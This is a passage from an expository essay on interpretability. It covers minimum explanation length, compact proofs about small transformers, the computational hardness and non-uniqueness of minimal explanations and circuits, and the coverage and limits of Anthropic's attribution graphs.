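Suzuki and Wang note that one can extend the theorem to a model's internal workings by treating the internal values as part of the output. This allows for a much higher minimum. For example, a model with 32 layers that each produce 4,096 16-bit numbers generates about two million bits of internal activity per token. But a program that contains the model can recalculate all of those numbers from the prompt, so their complexity can't be much higher than that of the model itself, though nobody knows how much lower it is.

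### Complex but predictable outputs

For the inequality to require a long explanation, the right reply must be complex and the model must also predict it well. Those conditions often conflict, as three artificial tasks show:

| Right output | Complexity | Lowest average surprise for any model | Minimum length of an exact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new coin flips each time | about 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | almost none |
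| "01" repeated 500 times | very low | 0 bits | almost none |
| The same 1,000 random bits each time | about 1,000 bits | 0 bits | about 140 characters |

New coin flips are complex, but no model can predict them, so "each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1" exactly describes the best possible model. The repeated string is predictable, but a short program produces it. Only the fixed random string requires a long explanation, because a good model has to reproduce it and it has no shorter description.

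Suzuki and Wang use an example like the fixed string to prove that an output's complexity can exceed its unpredictability by any amount. This rules out the objection that the two are always about equal, which would leave the explanation nothing to supply. But their example is a single string, chosen because it has no short description, so it doesn't show how large the difference is in ordinary language.

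Arbitrary facts are probably the best real example of why a complete explanation may have to be long. A telephone number can't be worked out from its owner's name, yet a model that has memorised the number can give it with near certainty. An explanation of that one answer needs only to contain the number, but a global explanation has to cover every fact the model has memorised, which can make it very long.

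Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least as long as the longest local one, apart from a constant. Treating a list of prompts as a single prompt gives a stronger result. Suppose a model reliably answers ten million unrelated questions, and each answer has a complexity of 20 bits. The answers total 200 million bits, so an exact global explanation needs about 29 million characters, or roughly five million words. Most of it would be a list of facts. A developer who wants to know how the model retrieves facts doesn't need this list, but a complete explanation of the model's behaviour must include it.

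Much of what a language model does follows rules of grammar, arithmetic or style, and nobody knows how short a description of all those rules could be. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They think this complexity is high, because programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived. That is reasonable evidence that short programs that write well are hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

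### The hidden parts of a short explanation

The constant c is negative, and its magnitude grows with the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If that program contained the whole model, the model's name would be an exact explanation only a few characters long. The inequality would still hold, but c would be so negative that the inequality would no longer set a minimum length. The minimum is therefore meaningful only if the interpreting program is short compared with the complexity of the output.

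*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with this problem directly. It considers explanations that must work without the original model, so that someone can use them to turn inputs into outputs and check the results. It argues that one should count everything needed to do this:

| Part | What it does | Example |
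|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Translate inputs and outputs to and from the explanation's terms | Turning an application form into twelve scores |
| Decoder | Turns the explanation's concepts into usable values | Turning "the text mentions a rabbit" into a list of numbers |
| Selector | Determines where the explanation applies | Finding the applicants whom a local rule covers |
| Corrections | Fix the errors that remain | Listing the applications for which the rule is wrong |
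| Certificate | Allows someone to check the explanation | A proof that the rule and its corrections match the recorded decisions |

If an explanation, with all its parts included, gives exactly the same outputs as the model on a finite set of inputs, we can turn it into a program that simulates the model on those inputs. The full explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does the same. This is close to Rao's argument, but it emphasizes the parts that researchers often leave out when they report an explanation's size.

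The corrections to a simple rule can take up far more space than the rule itself. Suppose a one-sentence rule correctly predicts 990,000 of the bank's last million decisions. An exact explanation must also identify the other 10,000. If these follow no pattern, even the most efficient list takes about 81,000 bits, or more than 11,000 characters. A table of all the decisions would take a million bits, so the rule and its corrections together still save a great deal of space.

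The paper's experiments on a variety of models showed large gaps between an explanation's apparent size and its size with the omitted parts included. Local and approximate explanations save space only if the selector, the adapters or the list of disagreements is simple. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders would probably do badly by this standard, because recovering an activation from its description requires another copy of the language model.

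Whether this added length matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who claims to have compressed a model's behaviour into a few rules should count the software that makes the rules work as part of the explanation's length. An applicant refused by a bank doesn't need to reproduce the bank's decisions without its model, and an auditor can usually run the model to check a claim, so both can use an explanation that couldn't replace the model.

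### Compact proofs

Work on compact proofs is more hopeful, because it shows that understanding a model can greatly shorten the proof of a fact about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible sequences. The researchers then looked for short proofs that the accuracy was at least a certain level, measuring a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

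The obvious proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the models worked. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it in value. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

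Because the head blends the numbers in this way, there is no need to test every sequence. Take a sequence with four different numbers. If the model is right for every simpler sequence made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, it must also be right for the original sequence. This reduces the proof to about 34 million operations. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so an even shorter proof groups the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the whole group.

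| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Use the way the head blends numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, given the assumptions in the proof. Across the 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter ones tended to leave fewer values unexplained. Better understanding also improved the guarantee without lengthening the proof. The shortest proof in the table separates the average of certain quantities from their small variations. Without this step, the proof needed about as many operations but guaranteed only 34.9%.

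The shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees. The models' actual accuracy was 99.92%, but the shortest proof in the table guaranteed only 70.2%. Its simplified account of attention left out small effects, so it had to assume that these reduced accuracy as much as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part of the model to its worst value, instead of to zero or an average.

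Such worst-case assumptions can make a proof too weak to be useful. The main pattern in the attention head was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest made little difference to the model's accuracy. But attention multiplies several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some facts about a model's reliability may have no short proof.

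These results are consistent with the limits on exact explanations. The proofs establish a minimum accuracy, not the model's output for every sequence, and checking them requires the model's parameters, so they would not count as explanations that work without the model. But the results show that someone who wants to know one important fact about a model may need much less than a complete explanation.

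*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends this work to networks with a feed-forward layer, which the models of Gross and colleagues lacked. The networks add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network, but one group described the feed-forward layer by running through every possible input, which becomes infeasible with more inputs and gives little insight into how the layer works. The paper explains the layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

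Both studies concern very small networks performing simple mathematical tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because such proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But they note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, whose overlapping features add more noise.

### How much length does a small error save?

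Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem covers only exact explanations and leave approximate ones to future research. This is the most important gap in the argument, because most useful explanations are approximate. Requiring exactness can make an explanation much longer even when exceptions are rare. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* points out that sets of factors that guarantee a result are generally much larger than sets that allow a small error. In the earlier model with 1,000 factors, for example, guaranteeing the result took 251 factors, although one was almost always enough.

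Sometimes an explanation can cover more cases without becoming less certain. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which give a range of values for a factor instead of the applicant's actual value. "An income of at least £30,000 guarantees approval" covers far more applicants than "an income of £41,250 guarantees approval", but it uses the same factor and is about as long.

The inequality also partly covers approximate explanations. Suzuki and Wang note that a simpler substitute model may have a short, exact explanation if one accepts worse performance. An approximate explanation that assigns a probability to every reply is in effect such a substitute, so the inequality applies to the explanation's own predictions. In the earlier example, the model's surprise at the reply was 2,000 bits and the minimum length was 1,140 characters. If an approximate explanation has a surprise of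 3,000 bits, the minimum falls to about 1,000 characters. Each extra bit of surprise lowers the minimum by about one bit, so a slightly worse prediction doesn't remove the limit.

This applies only if the explanation is meant to predict the whole reply. An explanation that predicts only whether the model will refuse a request has to account for one bit per prompt, however long the reply is. A developer who cares only about refusals could therefore use a much shorter explanation and predict them just as accurately.

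To settle how long explanations of real models must be, researchers would need to know the minimum length for a given amount of error. A result about all possible functions would not be enough, because training may produce models with much more structure than a random function. Researchers would also have to decide which errors matter, since an explanation could be right about 99.99% of a model's replies and still miss a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. An auditor needs an explanation that may be wrong about harmless details but never about that behaviour, and nobody has yet worked out how short such an explanation could be for a large model.

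## Can the smallest explanation be found, and is there only one?

Even when a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. The obvious method is to test every set of factors, but each additional factor doubles the number of sets:

| Factors | Possible sets | Time at a billion sets per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
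| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 factors, which is too many to test every subset. The deletion algorithm instead tests each factor once, but it may return a sufficient set much larger than the smallest. Several proofs suggest that no fast method can always do better.

### Why the smallest sufficient set is hard to find

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, even if finding one takes a very long time. Whether a giant sudoku can be solved is one such question, since a completed grid is easy to check. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every question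 in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set for a network with ReLU units. The answer depends on what the other factors may do. The loan model, (a AND b) OR c, shows the difference for the set {c}:

| Guarantee | How to check {c} | Finding the smallest set in a network |
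|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Set a and b to 0 and run the model once | NP-complete |
| Robust | Make sure that no combination of a and b changes the output | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Probabilistic | Work out how many combinations of a and b keep the output | NP^PP-hard |

With a fixed baseline, checking a proposed set takes one run, so the only difficulty is finding the set. With a robust guarantee, the question becomes whether there is a set that keeps the output the same for all changes to the rest. Questions of this "there is, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. The hardest of them are probably much harder than NP-complete questions, because even checking a proposed answer means ruling out every counterexample. If the set left out 30 yes-or-no factors instead of two, there would be over a billion combinations to rule out. The probabilistic version requires counting the combinations that keep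 the output the same. A problem is NP^PP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem that combines an NP search with this kind of counting.

For n factors, Bassan and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a robust set within a factor of almost √n of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest one. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't apply exactly to any one size, but for an image of 784 pixels, √n is 28. If ten pixels were enough, a fast method might return nearly 280. For the other two guarantees, the factor is almost n. Returning the whole input already gives a set at most n times the size of the smallest non-empty one, so a fast method can promise little better than that.

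*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a model as simple as a decision tree. Finding the smallest set of changes that would reverse a decision is easy for a tree but NP-hard for a neural network. A bank that uses a decision tree could therefore quickly tell rejected applicants the fewest factors they would have to change, but might struggle to find the fewest that guaranteed their refusal.

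### Which questions about circuits are easy?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove similar results for the internal components of multi-layer perceptrons. These simple networks also serve as the feed-forward blocks of transformers.

| What to find | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit, up to a given size, that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
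| A set of neurons, up to a given size, whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A set of neurons, up to a given size, that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit with at least one neuron that it can't lose | easy | unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not another | easy | unknown |

The hard problems are still hard when the network is shallow. For the problems in the first three rows, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out five kinds of approximation, including methods that usually give the right answer and methods that usually finish quickly.

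The fourth row describes a quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of the grades that Hadad and colleagues distinguish. Such a circuit can be found quickly. Suppose a network has a million neurons, and someone removes them in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must make the output wrong. Testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range finds such a neuron in about 20 tests. The circuit just before that removal fails without this neuron, but it may contain thousands of others that it doesn't need.

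Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of popular search methods, which test components one at a time and remove those whose removal changes little. These methods run fast, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Their circuits are therefore likely to contain superfluous parts and to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

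One of their results is encouraging for researchers who worry about backups. If the list of candidate neurons is short, it is manageable to check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few of them, however large the network is.

### Are trained networks easier?

These proofs concern the worst case. To prove the fixed-baseline result, Bassan, Eliav and Gur turned logic puzzles into networks, so that finding the smallest sufficient set would also solve the puzzle. Training may never produce such a network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist. These solvers are often quick in practice, but the same translation isn't available for the Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems.

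Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example of how a model's structure can make the smallest explanation easier to find. For a model written as a compact circuit of logic gates, checking whether a single input can be left out of an explanation is as hard as proving that an NP-type puzzle has no solution. But for a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, Simas could determine which selections of blocks were sufficient. The tree sorts the 4.3 billion possible images into far fewer groups, each with one prediction. A selection is insufficient if two groups with different predictions can look the same on those blocks, so Simas could compare groups instead of individual images. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but across all possible images the tree needed 15.

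Neural networks have no such ready-made groups, but they can still be simplified. The program in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave similarly and tracks how much error this could cause. If a set of pixels guarantees the prediction in the smaller network despite this error, it does so in the original too. If the check fails, the merging may be the cause, so the program tries the counterexample on the original network. If the prediction holds there, the program splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

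| Images | Average time on the original network | Average time with merging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 41% |
| Small photographs | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 56% |

When Bassan and colleagues stopped both versions early, merging also gave smaller explanations. After 100 seconds on a digit, it left an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 without merging. The quicker heuristic methods Anchors and SIS, which test samples of inputs, produced sufficient explanations for at most 25% of the images. Even with merging, explaining a traffic sign takes nearly three hours. Merging also finds the same subset-minimal set as the deletion algorithm, so it speeds up the checks but doesn't solve the harder problem of finding the smallest set.

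### Training a model to explain itself

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proposes training a model to produce its own explanations. Along with its prediction, the model gives each input factor a score between 0 and 1, and the factors that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the model processes each input a second time with the factors outside the explanation changed. It is penalized if its prediction changes, and separately for a long explanation.

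In the tests for robust guarantees, the explanations included 1.4% of the pixels for handwritten digits, 13% for small photographs and 0.5% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the remaining pixels were changed, the predictions stayed the same in 99%, 90% and 81% of cases respectively. Accuracy rose slightly on the digits but fell by about 2% on the small photographs and 4.7% on ImageNet. Each explanation took a tiny fraction of a second to produce, while the other methods took about two to four minutes per image on ImageNet. Text needed much longer explanations, which for film reviews included 29% of the text when a blank token replaced the rest and about half when random words did.

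These explanations come without proof, because the test only checks whether an automated attack can find a change that alters the prediction, and an attack can miss such changes. On handwritten digits, 97.5% of the explanations from Anchors passed this test, but only 25% passed the proof-based test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the gap is large enough that the higher figures look optimistic. The method also requires a model trained for the purpose, so it can't explain one already in use.

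### Averages are easier than individual cases

*Unifying Formal Explanations* reaches a more surprising conclusion, which is that explaining a model's average behaviour can be easier than explaining one output. Take the earlier model that accepts a form if its two fields are both blank or both filled in. For an applicant who left both blank, fixing only one field made acceptance less likely, but across all applicants it makes the result easier to predict:

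| Fields fixed | Chance of the same result for this applicant | Average chance for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 70% |
| One | 10% | 82% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Fixing another field never lowers the average, because extra information can make some individual results harder to predict but can't do so on average. The deletion algorithm therefore works again, and Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed data set, it quickly finds a subset-minimal explanation of the average behaviour of any model that itself runs fast. If the fields are independent, another simple algorithm finds an explanation whose size is within a limited factor of the smallest. For a single output, they prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any such limit unless every NP problem has a fast solution. The results for average behaviour can therefore help an auditor who wants to know which fields drive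 a bank's decisions overall, but not an applicant who wants to know about one refusal.

### One refusal, fifteen explanations

Even with unlimited computing power, there may be no single smallest explanation. For the bank applicant who fell 11 points short, the nine-factor explanation given earlier leaves out income, time in job and length of credit history. Another nine-factor explanation leaves out income, time in job and savings, because full marks for all three would add only 10 points. In total there are 15 subset-minimal explanations, five with nine factors and ten with ten factors.

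There is only one smallest explanation if it must determine the output exactly for every possible input. Simas proves this by showing that if two sets of factors, I and J, each determine the output, then the factors they share also determine it. For any two inputs that agree on the shared factors, we can construct a third that has the first input's values for the factors in I and the second's values for everything else. The third input agrees with the first on all of I and with the second on all of J, so all three must give the same output. Repeating this for all the sets that determine the output leaves a single smallest one, made up of every factor that can affect the output.

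In the loan model this set is {a, b, c}, which is both complete and minimal. The two requirements don't conflict for a global explanation of this kind, but often only because it lists nearly every input.

The proof also requires the third input to be possible. If two hazard sensors always give the same reading, a controller could rely on either one, so there are two smallest sets. The explanation also stops being unique if it is allowed a small chance of error. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, for some models with n factors, the number of subset-minimal global explanations is then roughly proportional to 2ⁿ/√n, which is over 200,000 for 20 factors.

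### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network can also have more than one minimal circuit. The toy network that Hadad and colleagues used to illustrate grades of minimality has six components and therefore 64 possible circuits. Sixteen of these reproduce the network's output on every input, and five of the sixteen are subset-minimal.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits Méloux and colleagues (2025) with the most systematic evidence from trained networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal activity in causal tests. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size. Méloux and colleagues concluded that explanations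 of this kind are generally not unique.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a circuit computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third combines them. The third unit could compute "OR is on and AND is off" or "exactly one of OR and AND is on". These interpretations differ only if AND is on while OR is off, which no input can cause, so a researcher could tell them apart only by forcing the units into that state.

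Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models of about that size on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone. The model then usually ranked the intermediate answer, France, above the right one, Paris. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

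Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preferred answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. Even where Yavuz found no separate alternative, one could exist among the thousands of neurons outside the chosen 12.

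*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which two largely different sets of connections in a transformer each form a circuit that preserves the model's accuracy. The two sets must make nearly the same contribution to the output, and the model's preferred answer must be far enough ahead. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so it does not show how common this redundancy is.

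The size of the components also affects how consistent the results are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were very consistent within a task, but disabling another task's circuit did about as much damage as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. If repeated searches find the same circuit, it may therefore consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything.

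### Does it matter if there are many explanations?

Having several explanations is often harmless. In the loan model, {c} and {a, b} each guarantee approval and don't contradict each other, so an applicant needs only one of them to be sure of approval. Rival interpretations of a circuit are a bigger problem because they imply different behaviour after an intervention, and at most one can be right. Alternatives also matter for preventing a behaviour, because a backup mechanism missing from the chosen explanation can still produce it.

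Another problem is that whoever provides the explanation can choose among the valid ones. Each of the twelve factors is missing from at least one of the 15 explanations of the refusal. A bank that preferred not to mention postcodes could leave out postcode and income, and the other ten factors would still provably guarantee the refusal. Requiring the smallest explanation would prevent this, because the five smallest, with nine factors each, all include the postcode. But nobody knows how to reliably find the smallest explanation for a large neural network.

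Another solution is to collect many explanations and look for those that recur. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, to find the direction in a classifier's internal activity that corresponds to each concept. A set of concepts is sufficient if the classification stays the same when they erase all the other concepts in a vocabulary of 150 to 300.

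A single image can have thousands of subset-minimal explanations. For satellite images of lakes that one network misclassified as pasture, the search that found the most sufficient sets averaged 10,234 per image. The program then counts how many images each explanation fits. Canizales and colleagues report that a few short explanations cover a large majority of the images that share a behaviour. For some ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, which a developer could take as a sign that the classifier may recognise ships by their surroundings.

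The number of sufficient sets found depends partly on how concepts are erased. For correctly classified cars, one erasure method yielded 548 sets per image, another 92, and a third none within the time allowed. The search also assumes that restoring an erased concept never undoes the original classification, and Canizales and colleagues give some evidence for this. Ranking explanations by how many images they cover is a sensible way to summarise thousands of them, but a fault that affects only a few images could rank near the bottom.

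## How much of a large language model do current explanations cover?

Researchers measure the coverage of explanations in several ways, and the resulting percentages are easy to confuse. An explanation may account for 80% of the influences on one word or 60% of one behaviour, and a method may give useful results on a quarter of prompts, but none of these figures measures how much of the whole model has been explained.

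### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, explain why a language model chose a particular token on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They look instead for features, which usually respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. Their method has five steps:

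1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. It contains millions of features. Each feature reads a token's vector at one layer and contributes to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks. The result is the replacement model.
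3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections are the error nodes. Copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output. The influence of one feature on another is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
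5. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections that had little influence on the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento".

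An error node represents activity that affected the output but that the features did not capture. It has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a path back to one can go no further. In one case, Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

### What the scores measure

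To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore whether each influence is positive or negative, and scale the influences on each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix and I is the identity matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

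Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the weighted average is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78. Long chains make the difference larger. If a chain has five steps and features or tokens explain 80% of the input at each, the completeness score is 0.80 but the replacement score is only 0.33.

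Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a representative graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains, which have more steps where errors can arise.

These scores come from an 18-layer research model, not from Haiku. They also treat the attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well without explaining why the model attended to one word rather than another.

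Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and all but about one in 500 connections. Because the scores count removed nodes as errors, one can see how much coverage each level of pruning costs. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
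| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of what the score measures, while going from 137 to 236 nodes adds only four points. A short explanation can therefore be fairly good, but the remaining detail is spread over many small influences.

Most readers never see the pruned graph either. They see published diagrams, in which the researchers have grouped related features by hand and left out parts they consider boring but the model needs, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, so the diagrams' coverage is unknown.

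### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. It is still useful because the published examples are all successes and, taken alone, would suggest that the method works more often than it does.

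Attention is the most obvious gap in these graphs. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that name because it had followed "Aunt" before. A similar problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter beside that option, without showing how the model identified the option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. Other researchers have since extended the method to attention.

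The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires knowing why these features were inactive. Anthropic's researchers found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

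A replacement model can also give the right output through different internal steps from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the research model and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) suggests one reason. Using a toy model whose mechanism is known, it shows that a cross-layer transcoder can match the model's outputs while replacing a calculation with several steps by a sum of one-step calculations, which leaves out the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers, while the cross-layer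 version reduced the Copenhagen features to a single early step. Shorter chains raise the replacement score, so some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may come from skipping steps that the model takes.

### Does the unexplained part shrink with scale?

Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they use features to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activity they are given. Both leave some of the model's activity unexplained, and interpretability researchers sometimes call this remainder dark matter.

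| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

As Ameisen and colleagues added features for a given model, the error fell and the graph scores rose, though with diminishing returns. But Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the research model's and still left nearly twice the error. The researchers used different training data and different penalties for active features, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the number of features has to grow with the model just to keep the error constant.

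An error of 11.5% can change a model's output because errors build up from layer to layer. The research model's replacement, without error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers excluded tokens that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence.

Larger transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours.

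Adding features can also make an explanation harder to read. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because different features covered different uses of the word. The features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Reducing the unexplained remainder therefore requires more features, and narrower ones.

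Imitating a model more closely does not always improve the explanation. In a 2025 replication by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 to match the model's final predictions more closely. The mismatch fell by about 40%, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also report that error nodes are often so common that the important circuits can't be traced.

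One way to avoid the remainder is to use the model's own neurons, which don't have to be approximated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that feed-forward neurons give explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. But transcoder features did much better than neurons in tests by Ameisen and colleagues. Those tests kept only the most active neurons, so how well neurons do may depend on how researchers select them.

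Even a narrow behaviour can involve many features. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be the object of "signed" or the subject of the next clause. They hand-labelled 65 features that affected how a model with 70 million parameters continued one type of fragment, and 155 for another. The circuits formed by these features scored 3.48 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in this model, and more than 1,000 in a model with 2 billion parameters.

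### A circuit for learning from examples

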